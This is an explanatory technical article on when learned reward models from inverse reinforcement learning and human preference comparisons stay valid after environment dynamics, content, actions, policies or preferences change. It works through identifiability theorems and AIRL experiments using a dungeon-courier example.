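# Reusing learned reward models as the environment keeps changing

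## Reward models and the ways an environment changes

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a state, an action, a trajectory or a response. Developers use the scores to train a policy, meaning a game-playing agent or language model, to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. The reward model is learned from human judgements about one version of an environment at one time. Games then get new levels, chat products get new features and users, and the policy itself improves. Developers can keep using the stored reward model if its scores remain valid after these changes, but otherwise someone has to collect new judgements.

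### A small game and its parts

In a dungeon on a grid of twenty-five squares, a courier has to pick up a key and leave through a locked door while a guard walks a fixed round. The state is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the positions of the courier and the guard and whether the courier holds the key. The actions are moving in one of four directions and picking up the key. The dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows an action in a given state. A move into a wall leaves the courier in place, the guard advances one square each turn, and the door opens only for a courier with the key. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one playthrough. Arora and Doshi (2018) give the formal version of this structure, the Markov decision process, in *A Survey of Inverse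 Reinforcement Learning*.

Their definition also includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the exit is worth 10 points and the discount factor is 0.9. A courier who leaves on the fourth action earns 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 points, and one who leaves on the eighth earns 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.78. The best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted total.

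Chat products fit the same scheme. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The state is the conversation so far and the character's instructions, the action is the next response, and the dynamics are whatever determines the user's reply.

### Learning a reward from people

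A designer can write some rewards by hand, such as ten points for an exit, but a hand-written reward is not a reward model. Suppose the studio uses the courier to test levels and wants it to play as a careful human would. Nobody has a formula for "careful", so a designer can't write that reward by hand.

One option is to record careful people playing and search for a reward function that makes their play optimal. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward. The method's results are ambiguous because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward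 of zero everywhere explains all behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

The other option is to show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this with clips one to two seconds long from Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no one had a workable hand-written reward. A reward model trained on such choices is called a preference model. In chat, the two pieces of behaviour are responses to the same conversation.

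To turn choices into scores, most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of a response, or the sum of the step-by-step scores over a clip. Training adjusts r so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

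The predicted probability that people choose A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. Doubling both scores widens the gap to 2 and raises the probability to 0.88, but adding 10 to both changes neither the gap nor the probability. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, which is why Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them.

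The missing zero point is harmless when scores are used only to rank two candidates, but it can do damage in other uses. If every step in the dungeon earns three extra points, a courier who dodges the guard forever collects a discounted total of 30, while one who leaves on the fourth action collects about 17.6. In language models, the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to many prompts and kept the top-scoring 30 percent. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction did not change the ranking within any prompt, but it made the selected set less helpful for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who stores a reward model with a rule such as "accept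 anything above 5" is relying on a zero point that the training comparisons never fixed.

### Why anyone would keep an old reward model

Human preference labels are expensive and slow to collect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of one label at about a dollar or more as of 2026, and sometimes at over ten dollars per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range of 10 to 70 cents per pair. Time was the bottleneck in that project, because fewer than twenty trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 50,000 new comparisons take four to six months, which is too slow for a game that is patched every month.

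Labels from AI models weaken this argument considerably. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts their cost at one to two cents per pair, including generating the responses. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but more biased. Where synthetic labels are good enough, saving money is no longer much of a reason to keep an old reward model. But synthetic labels reflect changes in users' tastes poorly unless somebody writes those changes into the labelling instructions.

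The more principled reason to reuse a reward is that it should describe the goal without prescribing how to reach it. If the designers knock down a wall in the dungeon, the old policy keeps taking the longer route, but ten points for reaching the exit is still the right reward, and a new policy trained on it will find the gap. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a slight change in how noisy the environment is can make a policy unusable, whereas a reward probably only needs extending to any new states. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) add in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward can also be reused in an unchanged environment to train a new policy with a stronger algorithm or a different architecture.

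All of this holds most clearly for the true reward, because a learned reward may also favor part of the route the players took. If the careful players in the recordings always took the left corridor, a reward fitted to them can end up giving points for the left corridor. McKinney and colleagues found learned rewards that failed to train new agents even in the original environment.

### Five kinds of change

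A change in dynamics means that the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. In the dungeon, the designers might cover the floor with ice, so that one step carries the courier two squares. The guard's round alters the state every turn, but it is not a change in dynamics because the guard keeps following the same rule. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They don't count obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule as a shift, but they do count replacing that rule with random moves. In a chat product, the dynamics depend largely on the users. Meta trained an auxiliary model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. If the app began to send reminders, the same response would draw more replies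 than before, and the prediction would be too low.

Content covers the levels, objects, characters, prompts and features that the environment presents. An update to the dungeon might add pits, or repaint the walls so that familiar rooms look different. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a driving simulator in which a preference-trained reward model learned to reward staying on the road and off the grass. The model still worked after small shifts, but it could no longer guide the driving plans reliably once two cues changed at the same time. In Meta's chat example, the reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts, so the developers collected extra preference pairs to correct it.

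The action set is everything the policy can do, including any tools it can call. If the courier is given a lockpick, it no longer needs the key, but no recorded playthrough shows it getting by without one. Meta's characters gained image generation, at first only when a user asked for a picture and, from the next version, also without being asked. Comparisons between text responses don't show whether a picture suits a given moment, so Nie and colleagues gathered new preference data for image generation and kept only the examples on which several reviewers agreed.

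The policy can change even when the environment does not. An early courier wanders near the entrance, so most of the labelled clips come from there. A better one reaches the vault, where there are few labels. In chat, a reward model typically learns from responses written by an early version of the language model, then scores responses from a version that further training has changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the resulting over-optimisation as a case of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a reward model was trained on and the data it now scores. When the policy causes this difference, it is called policy-induced shift. Wibowo and colleagues leave ordinary policy updates out of their definition because nothing in the environment has changed. That is sensible for judging how robust a policy is,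 but it does not work for a reward model, because the policy's behaviour is the reward model's input.

Finally, people's preferences can change. The studio may decide that careful play finds too few bugs and prefer a courier who explores every corner. At Meta, version 12 used emojis so heavily that the developers adjusted the guidelines for annotators, so a response that won under the old guidelines could lose under the new ones. Meta otherwise changed its guidelines as little as it could, and says this is why labels from different months did not conflict.

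Product updates usually combine several of these changes. When Meta added image generation, it introduced a new action, retrained the policy and gave annotators new questions. Wibowo and colleagues warn that strong performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another, and that using interaction data alone to identify which component changed is an open problem.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

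Statisticians distinguish two kinds of change that are often both called "drift". In covariate shift, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines it, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y given x), the distribution of correct answers for a given input, stays the same. In concept drift, P(y given x) changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of concept drift in which the same article is local news for one newspaper and world news for another.

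For a preference model, x is a pair of responses or clips and y is the one people choose. When new levels or a better policy bring unfamiliar pairs, the old labels are still correct but cover too few cases. When people's preferences change, some of the old labels become wrong, and adding more labels like them makes the model more confidently wrong. Falling accuracy alone is not enough to determine which change has happened. For example, either could explain why agreement between Meta's reward models and annotators fell to about 55 to 60 percent of comparisons in later batches of past conversations.

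Asking people the same question again is a more direct check, but people sometimes answer differently anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions. On average, participants changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and did so more often when the comparison involved harder trade-offs. Some participants seem to have moved to simpler decision rules, while others varied more or less at random. The percentages may not apply to choices between chat responses, which have lower stakes. Still, a few reversed labels are weak evidence that preferences have changed.

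Changed dynamics don't fit neatly into either category. A reward model may score a state alone, a state and an action, or a state, an action and the next state. Suppose it scores a state and an action, and has learned to reward stepping onto a plank because the plank used to lead to the key. If the plank now drops the courier into a pit, the right score for the same input has changed, even though the goal is still to get the key. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes the equivalent problem at traffic lights, where the same number of waiting cars can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes once traffic patterns change. A reward model that also takes the next state into account can avoid the error with the plank, provided it has data on pits.

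| Change | What shifts | How it can invalidate a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Inputs, and sometimes the correct answers | Actions keep scores that reflect consequences they no longer have |
| Content | Mostly inputs | Unfamiliar objects or prompts get scores with little data behind them |
| Action set | Mostly inputs | No label covers the new behaviour, so its score may be far too high or too low |
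| Policy | Inputs | Training steers behaviour towards places where the scores are mistakenly high |
| What people want | Correct answers | Familiar behaviour gets a ranking that people no longer agree with |

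## What a reward learned in one environment guarantees in another

A reward is supposed to transfer better than a policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) illustrates this with driving. Engineers might record a car in one city, infer a reward from the recordings, and use it to train a different car in another city. That works if the recordings determine the driver's true reward, but two rewards that explain the same driving in the first city can lead to different driving in the second.

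A learned reward can transfer worse than a copied policy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated environments with the same reward but different dynamics, each with 20 states and five actions. They inferred a reward from 100 expert trajectories in a single environment, then computed the best policy for it in each of 1,000 new environments. They also copied the expert's behaviour directly and used that policy in all the new environments. In the worst new environment, the inferred reward led to a loss of 0.18 relative to the best possible policy, while the copied policy's loss was 0.15. The loss from the inferred reward fell to 0.03 when the 100 trajectories came in rotation from ten environments that differed from one another by similar amounts. When the differences were uneven, rotation reduced the loss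 only from 0.24 to 0.20.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is a way of changing a reward without changing which policies are best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero once the episode has ended. In the sum of a trajectory's discounted rewards, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. All trajectories from the same start therefore lose the same amount under any dynamics.

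Suppose the courier stands at a fork in the dungeon. A plank leads to a vault, where the last move of the game earns 10 points, and a staircase leads to a cellar, where the last move earns 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plank is worth 9 points and the stairs 3.6. Now suppose the vault has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero. Entering the vault then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, and the last move there earns 10 − 10 = 0, so the two routes are still worth 9 and 3.6. The new reward gives points for entering the vault instead of leaving it, but couriers behave identically under both rewards, so a developer can't tell from recordings of this dungeon which one is true.

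An update then swaps the two routes, so that the plank leads to the cellar and the stairs to the vault. If the developer stored the shaped reward as a function of (s, a, s′), it gives 9 points for entering the vault by any route, so a newly trained courier correctly takes the stairs. If the developer stored it as a function of (s, a), it gives the 9 points for stepping onto the plank. After the update, the plank appears to be worth 9 + 3.6 = 12.6 points and the stairs nothing, so the new courier takes the plank and gets only 3.6 points when it could have had 9.

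In general, a reward that depends only on the state and action has to replace Φ(s′) with its average over the next states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the resulting term as γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), where E is the average under the training environment's dynamics. Those dynamics become part of the stored reward, so the term stops cancelling when they change.

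The cancellation also fails if the discount factor γ changes, even if the dungeon stays the same and the reward was stored in full. Suppose the learned reward gives the cellar a potential of 100 and the vault none. Going down the stairs earns 90 points, and the last move in the cellar earns 4 − 100 = −96. At a discount factor of 0.9, the stairs are worth 90 − 86.4 = 3.6 points, as they should be. If a developer retrains the courier with a factor of 0.8, the stairs appear to be worth 90 − 76.8 = 13.2 points against 8 for the plank, and the courier chooses the wrong route. Each state visited after the start adds an error equal to its potential times the difference between the old and new discount factors. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate observe, developers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

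Adding a constant to every step's reward is a special case of potential shaping only if the game never ends. In a game that ends, the potential has to be zero at the exit, and a constant bonus doesn't meet that condition. This is why three extra points per step could keep a courier in the dungeon forever.

### Redistribution over next states

Demonstrations leave a second ambiguity when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a courier can jump or walk, and the game ends after that one move. The jump is equally likely to reach a ledge, worth 10 points, or a pit, worth −10. Walking earns 1 point. The jump is worth 0 on average, so walking is the better choice. A learned reward of −20 for the ledge and +20 for the pit also makes the jump worth 0 on average, so walking is still the better choice.

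An update makes the jump succeed 90 percent of the time. The jump's true value rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, so the courier should jump. Under the learned reward, its value is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 20 = −16 points, so a courier trained on that reward keeps walking.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this S′-redistribution. It covers every change to R(s, a, s′) that preserves the average reward for each state and action under the current dynamics, so it allows any reward for a transition that never happens. If the jump always reached the ledge, the demonstrations would not constrain the reward for the pit.

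The simplest reward that fits the demonstrations, zero for both landings, also fails, so avoiding perverse-looking rewards such as −20 for a safe landing isn't enough. Under the simplest reward, the jump is still worth 0 after the update, and the courier still walks. Storing the reward as a function of (s, a) makes redistribution impossible, since there are no separate landings to score, but the stored value of the jump is again 0. Skalse and colleagues note that leaving out the next state amounts to assuming that the true reward doesn't depend on it, which is false here.

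### The impossibility theorems

Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing a Boltzmann-rational expert's full policy in a fixed environment leaves only these two ambiguities. Such an expert takes every action with some probability but strongly favours the better ones. The same result holds for an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. An expert that takes only optimal actions leaves more ambiguity, because its choices don't show how much worse the alternatives are.

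The remaining ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. But shaping and redistribution are defined for a particular discount factor and particular dynamics, so the result doesn't carry over when those change.

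For changed dynamics, Skalse and colleagues show how bad the outcome can be. Take any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any table of values for states and actions. Some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and, wherever the dynamics have changed, has exactly the average values in the table. The proof needs two linear equations for each state and action. In the jump example, let x be the learned reward for the ledge and y the one for the pit:

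0.5x + 0.5y = 0 (the reward fits the old behaviour)

0.9x + 0.1y = L (the jump has the value L after the update)

The solution is x = 1.25L and y = −1.25L for any number L. The equations can be solved whenever the two sets of probabilities differ, even slightly. If the jump's success rate had risen only from 50 to 51 percent, the solution would be x = 50L.

The later paper by Skalse and Abate proves that if the demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by redistribution, any change in the dynamics, even a tiny one in a single state, means the learned reward may have the wrong optimal policies. The same is true of any change in the discount factor if the demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. Skalse and Abate also measure the possible error with a distance between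 rewards, from 0 to 1, that reflects how much a policy trained on one reward can lose under the other. After either change, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be at distance 1.

These theorems assume finitely many states and actions and unlimited demonstrations, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help. They are worst-case results, but they apply to ordinary goals as well as unusual ones, because for every true reward, some reward that fits the data well goes badly wrong after the environment changes. Skalse and Abate also consider algorithms that prefer some rewards to others, such as simple ones. This preference makes no difference if the optimal policies must be guaranteed correct for every possible true reward. It can help when the true reward is probably simple too, but nobody has established how often that is so for people's actual goals.

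Changing the starting states causes a different problem, because trajectories contain no information about states that the courier could never reach from the old starting points. Skalse and colleagues find that the reward in those states can take any value. If an update starts the courier in a wing of the dungeon that used to be sealed, the learned reward's scores there come from the learning algorithm's tendencies. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends a result of this kind to continuous states and actions. With fixed dynamics and starting states, demonstrations determine a reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places that the expert has zero probability of visiting.

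The same sensitivity affects the original inference. An algorithm that infers a reward from play needs to know the dynamics and the discount factor behind that play. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is even slightly wrong, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be at a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one. A studio with recordings from last year's build should therefore fit the reward using last year's dynamics. The discount factor is harder to get right, because nobody knows how much human players discount the future or whether they do so at a constant rate.

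### Why a second environment helps

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that transfer is possible under stronger assumptions. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which rules out redistribution, and that its size is bounded. They also assume that the expert's behaviour is random enough to give every action a nonzero probability, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. A developer can meet this last condition by starting some trajectories in every state.

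Potential shaping is still possible under these assumptions, but its form depends on the dynamics. Shaping could shift points from the last move in the vault to the step onto the plank in the original dungeon, but only to the step onto the stairs in the version with the routes swapped. A developer who records good players in both versions can therefore rule out a reward that gives 9 points for the plank, because players in the second version take the stairs.

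Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general condition. For each environment, the possible shaping terms form a subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane in the space of all rewards. If the subspaces of two environments have nothing in common except adding a constant, two experts with the same goal determine the reward up to that constant. A policy trained on the reward is then optimal in any other environment where the goal is the same. (The constant is harmless here because these environments run forever.)

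This condition assumes perfect knowledge of both experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it is too weak when a developer has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In one environment the actions have no effect. In the other, one action has a very small effect in one state. The two environments satisfy the condition, but the expert's behaviour is almost random in both because its actions have little or no effect. The opposite of the true reward therefore fits that behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. In a third environment where the actions do matter, a policy trained on the opposite reward performs badly.

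The guarantee depends on how different the two subspaces are, which principal angles measure. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero because both environments allow adding a constant to the reward. The second is zero if the environments share another form of shaping and small if they nearly do.

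Suppose both experts come within ε̂ of the best possible score under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

under the true reward. Here θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the environment and on the kind of randomness in the expert's behaviour. The geometry resembles locating a point from two blurred lines on a map. Lines that cross at right angles leave a small patch of possible positions, while nearly parallel lines leave a long sliver. If the angle shrinks from 90 degrees to 10, the limit on the loss becomes about 66 times larger.

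The formula is of little use for calculating actual losses because its constants are so large. For the most common kind of randomness, the limit contains the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that factor alone is 5¹², or about 244 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether smaller ones exist.

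Their experiment supports the qualitative prediction. They used a grid on which wind sometimes pushes the agent one square further, and inferred a reward from one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind. They then trained policies on that reward in two test environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but the action controls shifted round. They varied the chance of a push from 1 to 100 percent and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. A higher chance of a push made the two training environments more different, which increased the second principal angle, and the learned reward transferred better to both test environments.

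A developer with only one environment can use an assumption in place of a second. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. For example, a studio could assume that waiting has zero reward everywhere in the dungeon. If waiting leaves the state unchanged, potential shaping would add (γ − 1)Φ(s) to its reward, so the assumption forces every potential to be zero. The studio can then transfer the reward to new dynamics or a new discount factor. But the demonstrations can't confirm the assumption, and if players dislike waiting near the guard, the transferred reward will be wrong.

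### Why small changes can be safe

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a result for a single training environment. The loss in a changed environment is at most

(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max)

where D is the largest possible distance between two rewards under consideration and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. A small enough change in the dynamics keeps θ_max small, and the loss is then small as well.

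This is compatible with the theorem that even a tiny change removes every guarantee, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards through D. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow rewards of any size, so an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics can have an arbitrarily large effect. In the jump example, when the success rate rises from 50 to 51 percent, a learned reward needs scores of 50L and −50L to give the jump a false value of L. To make the jump look better than walking, it would have to score the landings at more than 50 points in either direction. If the developer knows that no landing is worth more than 20 points either way, every reward that fits the old behaviour still favours walking until the success rate passes 52.5 percent, and walking is in fact the better choice up to 55 percent.

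The two papers also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores scale, so a reward and its exact opposite are at distance 1 even if both involve only thousandths of a point. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count the points lost, which would be very few in that case. They agree that exact transfer from a single environment is impossible without further restrictions on the reward, and their positive result depends on accepting some loss.

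Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general guarantee covers only slight adjustments to probabilities, and a typical game patch changes far more than that. For 100 states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, their upper limit on the sine of θ_max is about 40 times the size of the change in the dynamics. If one action in one state goes from a 50 to a 51 percent chance of success, the limit is 0.57. If the chance goes from 50 to 90 percent, the limit is about 23, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. The true angle may be much smaller, and a developer who knows both sets of dynamics can compute it.

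### What comparisons leave open

Preference models avoid much of this trouble. People shown one clip of a courier landing on the ledge and another of a courier falling into the pit choose the ledge, which rules out a reward of −20 for the ledge and +20 for the pit. A demonstration records the player's decision to jump or walk, which depends on the average result, while a comparison can show which individual result people prefer. The reward model can use this information only if its input includes where the courier lands.

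Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons can't determine about a reward if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows their results beside those for demonstrations.

| Data | What remains undetermined | Changes that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in one environment | Potential shaping, redistribution, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Dynamics, discount factor, starting states |
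| Comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Discount factor, starting states, dynamics that open up new transitions |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, from any state | Rewards for impossible transitions | Dynamics that make those transitions possible |

The last row describes an unusually rich dataset that includes comparisons between a single step and an empty clip. A developer can calculate the step's reward directly from these comparisons. For example, if people prefer the step 73 percent of the time, its reward is 1. Real projects don't collect these comparisons, so the zero point of their reward models stays unknown.

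If the reward model takes the next state as an input, the shaping in the second row still cancels under new dynamics, so it is harmless. It still causes errors if the discount factor changes.

The results for comparisons also depend on people making mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If people always chose the better clip, a developer would learn only the order of the rewards. Scores of 2 for the ledge, 1 for walking and −10 for the pit put the three outcomes in the right order. But if the jump succeeds 90 percent of the time, these scores give it an expected value of 0.8, less than walking, when its true value is 8. Occasional mistakes show how large the gaps are, because people reverse close choices more often. Measuring a wide gap takes a great deal of data because reversals are rare. The true gap between the ledge and walking is 9 points, for which the model predicts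 one reversed choice in about 8,100. A few hundred labels can't distinguish a gap of 9 from a gap of 7 or 15, although that difference may determine whether jumping is better than walking when the odds of the jump change.

When a reward is learned from comparisons, then, its guarantees in a new environment depend mainly on which transitions the labelled clips contain, and how often. Suppose an update lets the courier land on a moving platform. Landing there was impossible in the old dungeon, so even a perfect set of old comparisons gives no information about the reward for doing so. The comparisons constrain the rewards of reachable but rare states only slightly more. The theory assumes unlimited data, but in practice these states get few labels, which leave a wide range of scores possible.

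Research on demonstrations has begun to quantify coverage. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and split the transfer error into two parts. The first shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but have no effect on the expert's behaviour in any of the training environments. More demonstrations from the same environments never reduce this second part, so the developer has to add a different environment. Hao and colleagues divide how often the best policy in the new environment visits each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the old data. The guarantee weakens as this ratio grows, and there is no guarantee if the new policy relies on a pair that the old data never contains.

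## Training a reward model to survive changed dynamics

A developer who wants a learned reward to keep working after the dynamics change can either restrict its form so that it cannot encode the old dynamics, or collect data that rules out bad candidate rewards. Researchers tried restriction first. Most of their experiments run in simulators, with trained policies in place of human experts. Each simulator has a hand-written reward, which the researchers hide from the learning algorithm and use to generate the expert behaviour and grade the result.

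### A policy against a discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a move comes from the expert's recordings or from the policy. In their method, known as AIRL, the discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s))

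Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, which the algorithm already knows, and f is a neural network. Training repeats three steps. The policy acts in the environment, the algorithm adjusts f so that D separates the policy's actions from the expert's, and the policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D). This reward simplifies to f − log π, which is f plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

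Suppose expert couriers at the fork take the plank 90 percent of the time and the untrained policy takes it 30 percent of the time. If both visit the fork equally often, the best discriminator gives a step onto the plank a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent chance of being the expert's. A step onto the stairs gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5 percent. The policy's rewards are then log 3, or about 1.1, for the plank and log(1/7), or about −1.9, for the stairs, so it learns to take the plank more often. Once it does so 90 percent of the time, the discriminator gives either step a 50 percent chance of being the expert's, and both rewards are zero.

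At that point f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, log 0.9 for the plank and log 0.1 for the stairs. This is a valid reward in the original dungeon, but it only records what the expert did there. If an update swaps the two routes, f still assigns the plank the higher reward.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, and they can absorb the information f needs about where an action leads. In the dungeon, r would be 10 in the vault and 4 in the cellar, while h would be the expected total reward from each state onwards. After an update, the developer discards h and trains a new courier on r alone.

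The split works because r depends only on the state. If r could also depend on the action, it could again assign the vault's points to the step onto the plank. As it is, r gives the fork the same score whichever way the courier goes next, so h has to account for the difference between the routes.

### When the split recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are decomposable, then any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour equals the true reward up to a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked.

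The small dungeon fails this test. The fork leads to both the vault and the cellar, which links those two rooms, but no state leads to both the fork and a room. A learned reward can therefore take 12 points off each room and add 10.8 at the fork. The vault is now worth −2 and the cellar −8, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the two routes still total 9 and 3.6 points. If an update then adds an exit at the fork, a new courier gets 10.8 points under the learned reward for leaving and 9 for going through the vault, so it leaves and earns nothing under the true reward.

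Letting the courier wait in place fixes this. Under the false reward, a courier could then collect 10.8 points a turn by standing at the fork forever, but the recorded players walk straight past it, so the recordings rule out that reward. Fu and colleagues mention the same remedy for environments where the agent can get from any state to any other.

The proof that AIRL itself finds the right r also assumes deterministic dynamics and training that reaches its optimum. If actions have uncertain results, each observed transition gives only a noisy estimate of the quantity that f should match.

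### The altered maze and the altered ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where acting in one state earned a reward of 1. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a new policy trained on it after they replaced the dynamics was optimal. When the learned reward also depended on the action, the new policy did only slightly better than random moves.

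The second test used a maze in which an agent has to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards favoured the old path, which the new wall blocked. A policy copied from the original maze scored −29.9 (scores closer to zero are better). *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the test and reports that AIRL scored −8.07 with a state-only reward and −19.28 with a state-action one.

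The third test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this made the affected joints about 150 times harder to move. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, while the copied policy scored −58.8 and failed to move forwards. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the policy trained on the learned reward scored about 41 percent as much.

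Later methods narrowed the gap. *f-IRL* (2020) reports a score of 232.5 on the same ant, also with a state-only reward. But that score is from its best run, while AIRL's is an average of five runs, so the comparison favors *f-IRL*.

The algorithm that trains the policy also affects how well the reward transfers. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent play, with SAC, which also reuses older play. The tests used altered mazes, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm then trained the new policy. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that this combination worked with reward models saved at six different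 points late in training, so it did not depend on stopping at one particular point. Arnob had earlier presented SAC-trained rewards as suitable for retraining policies on the same maze and ant. The studies differ in their implementations, and a developer can't assume that a state-only reward will transfer just because the theory allows it.

### What a state-only reward cannot express

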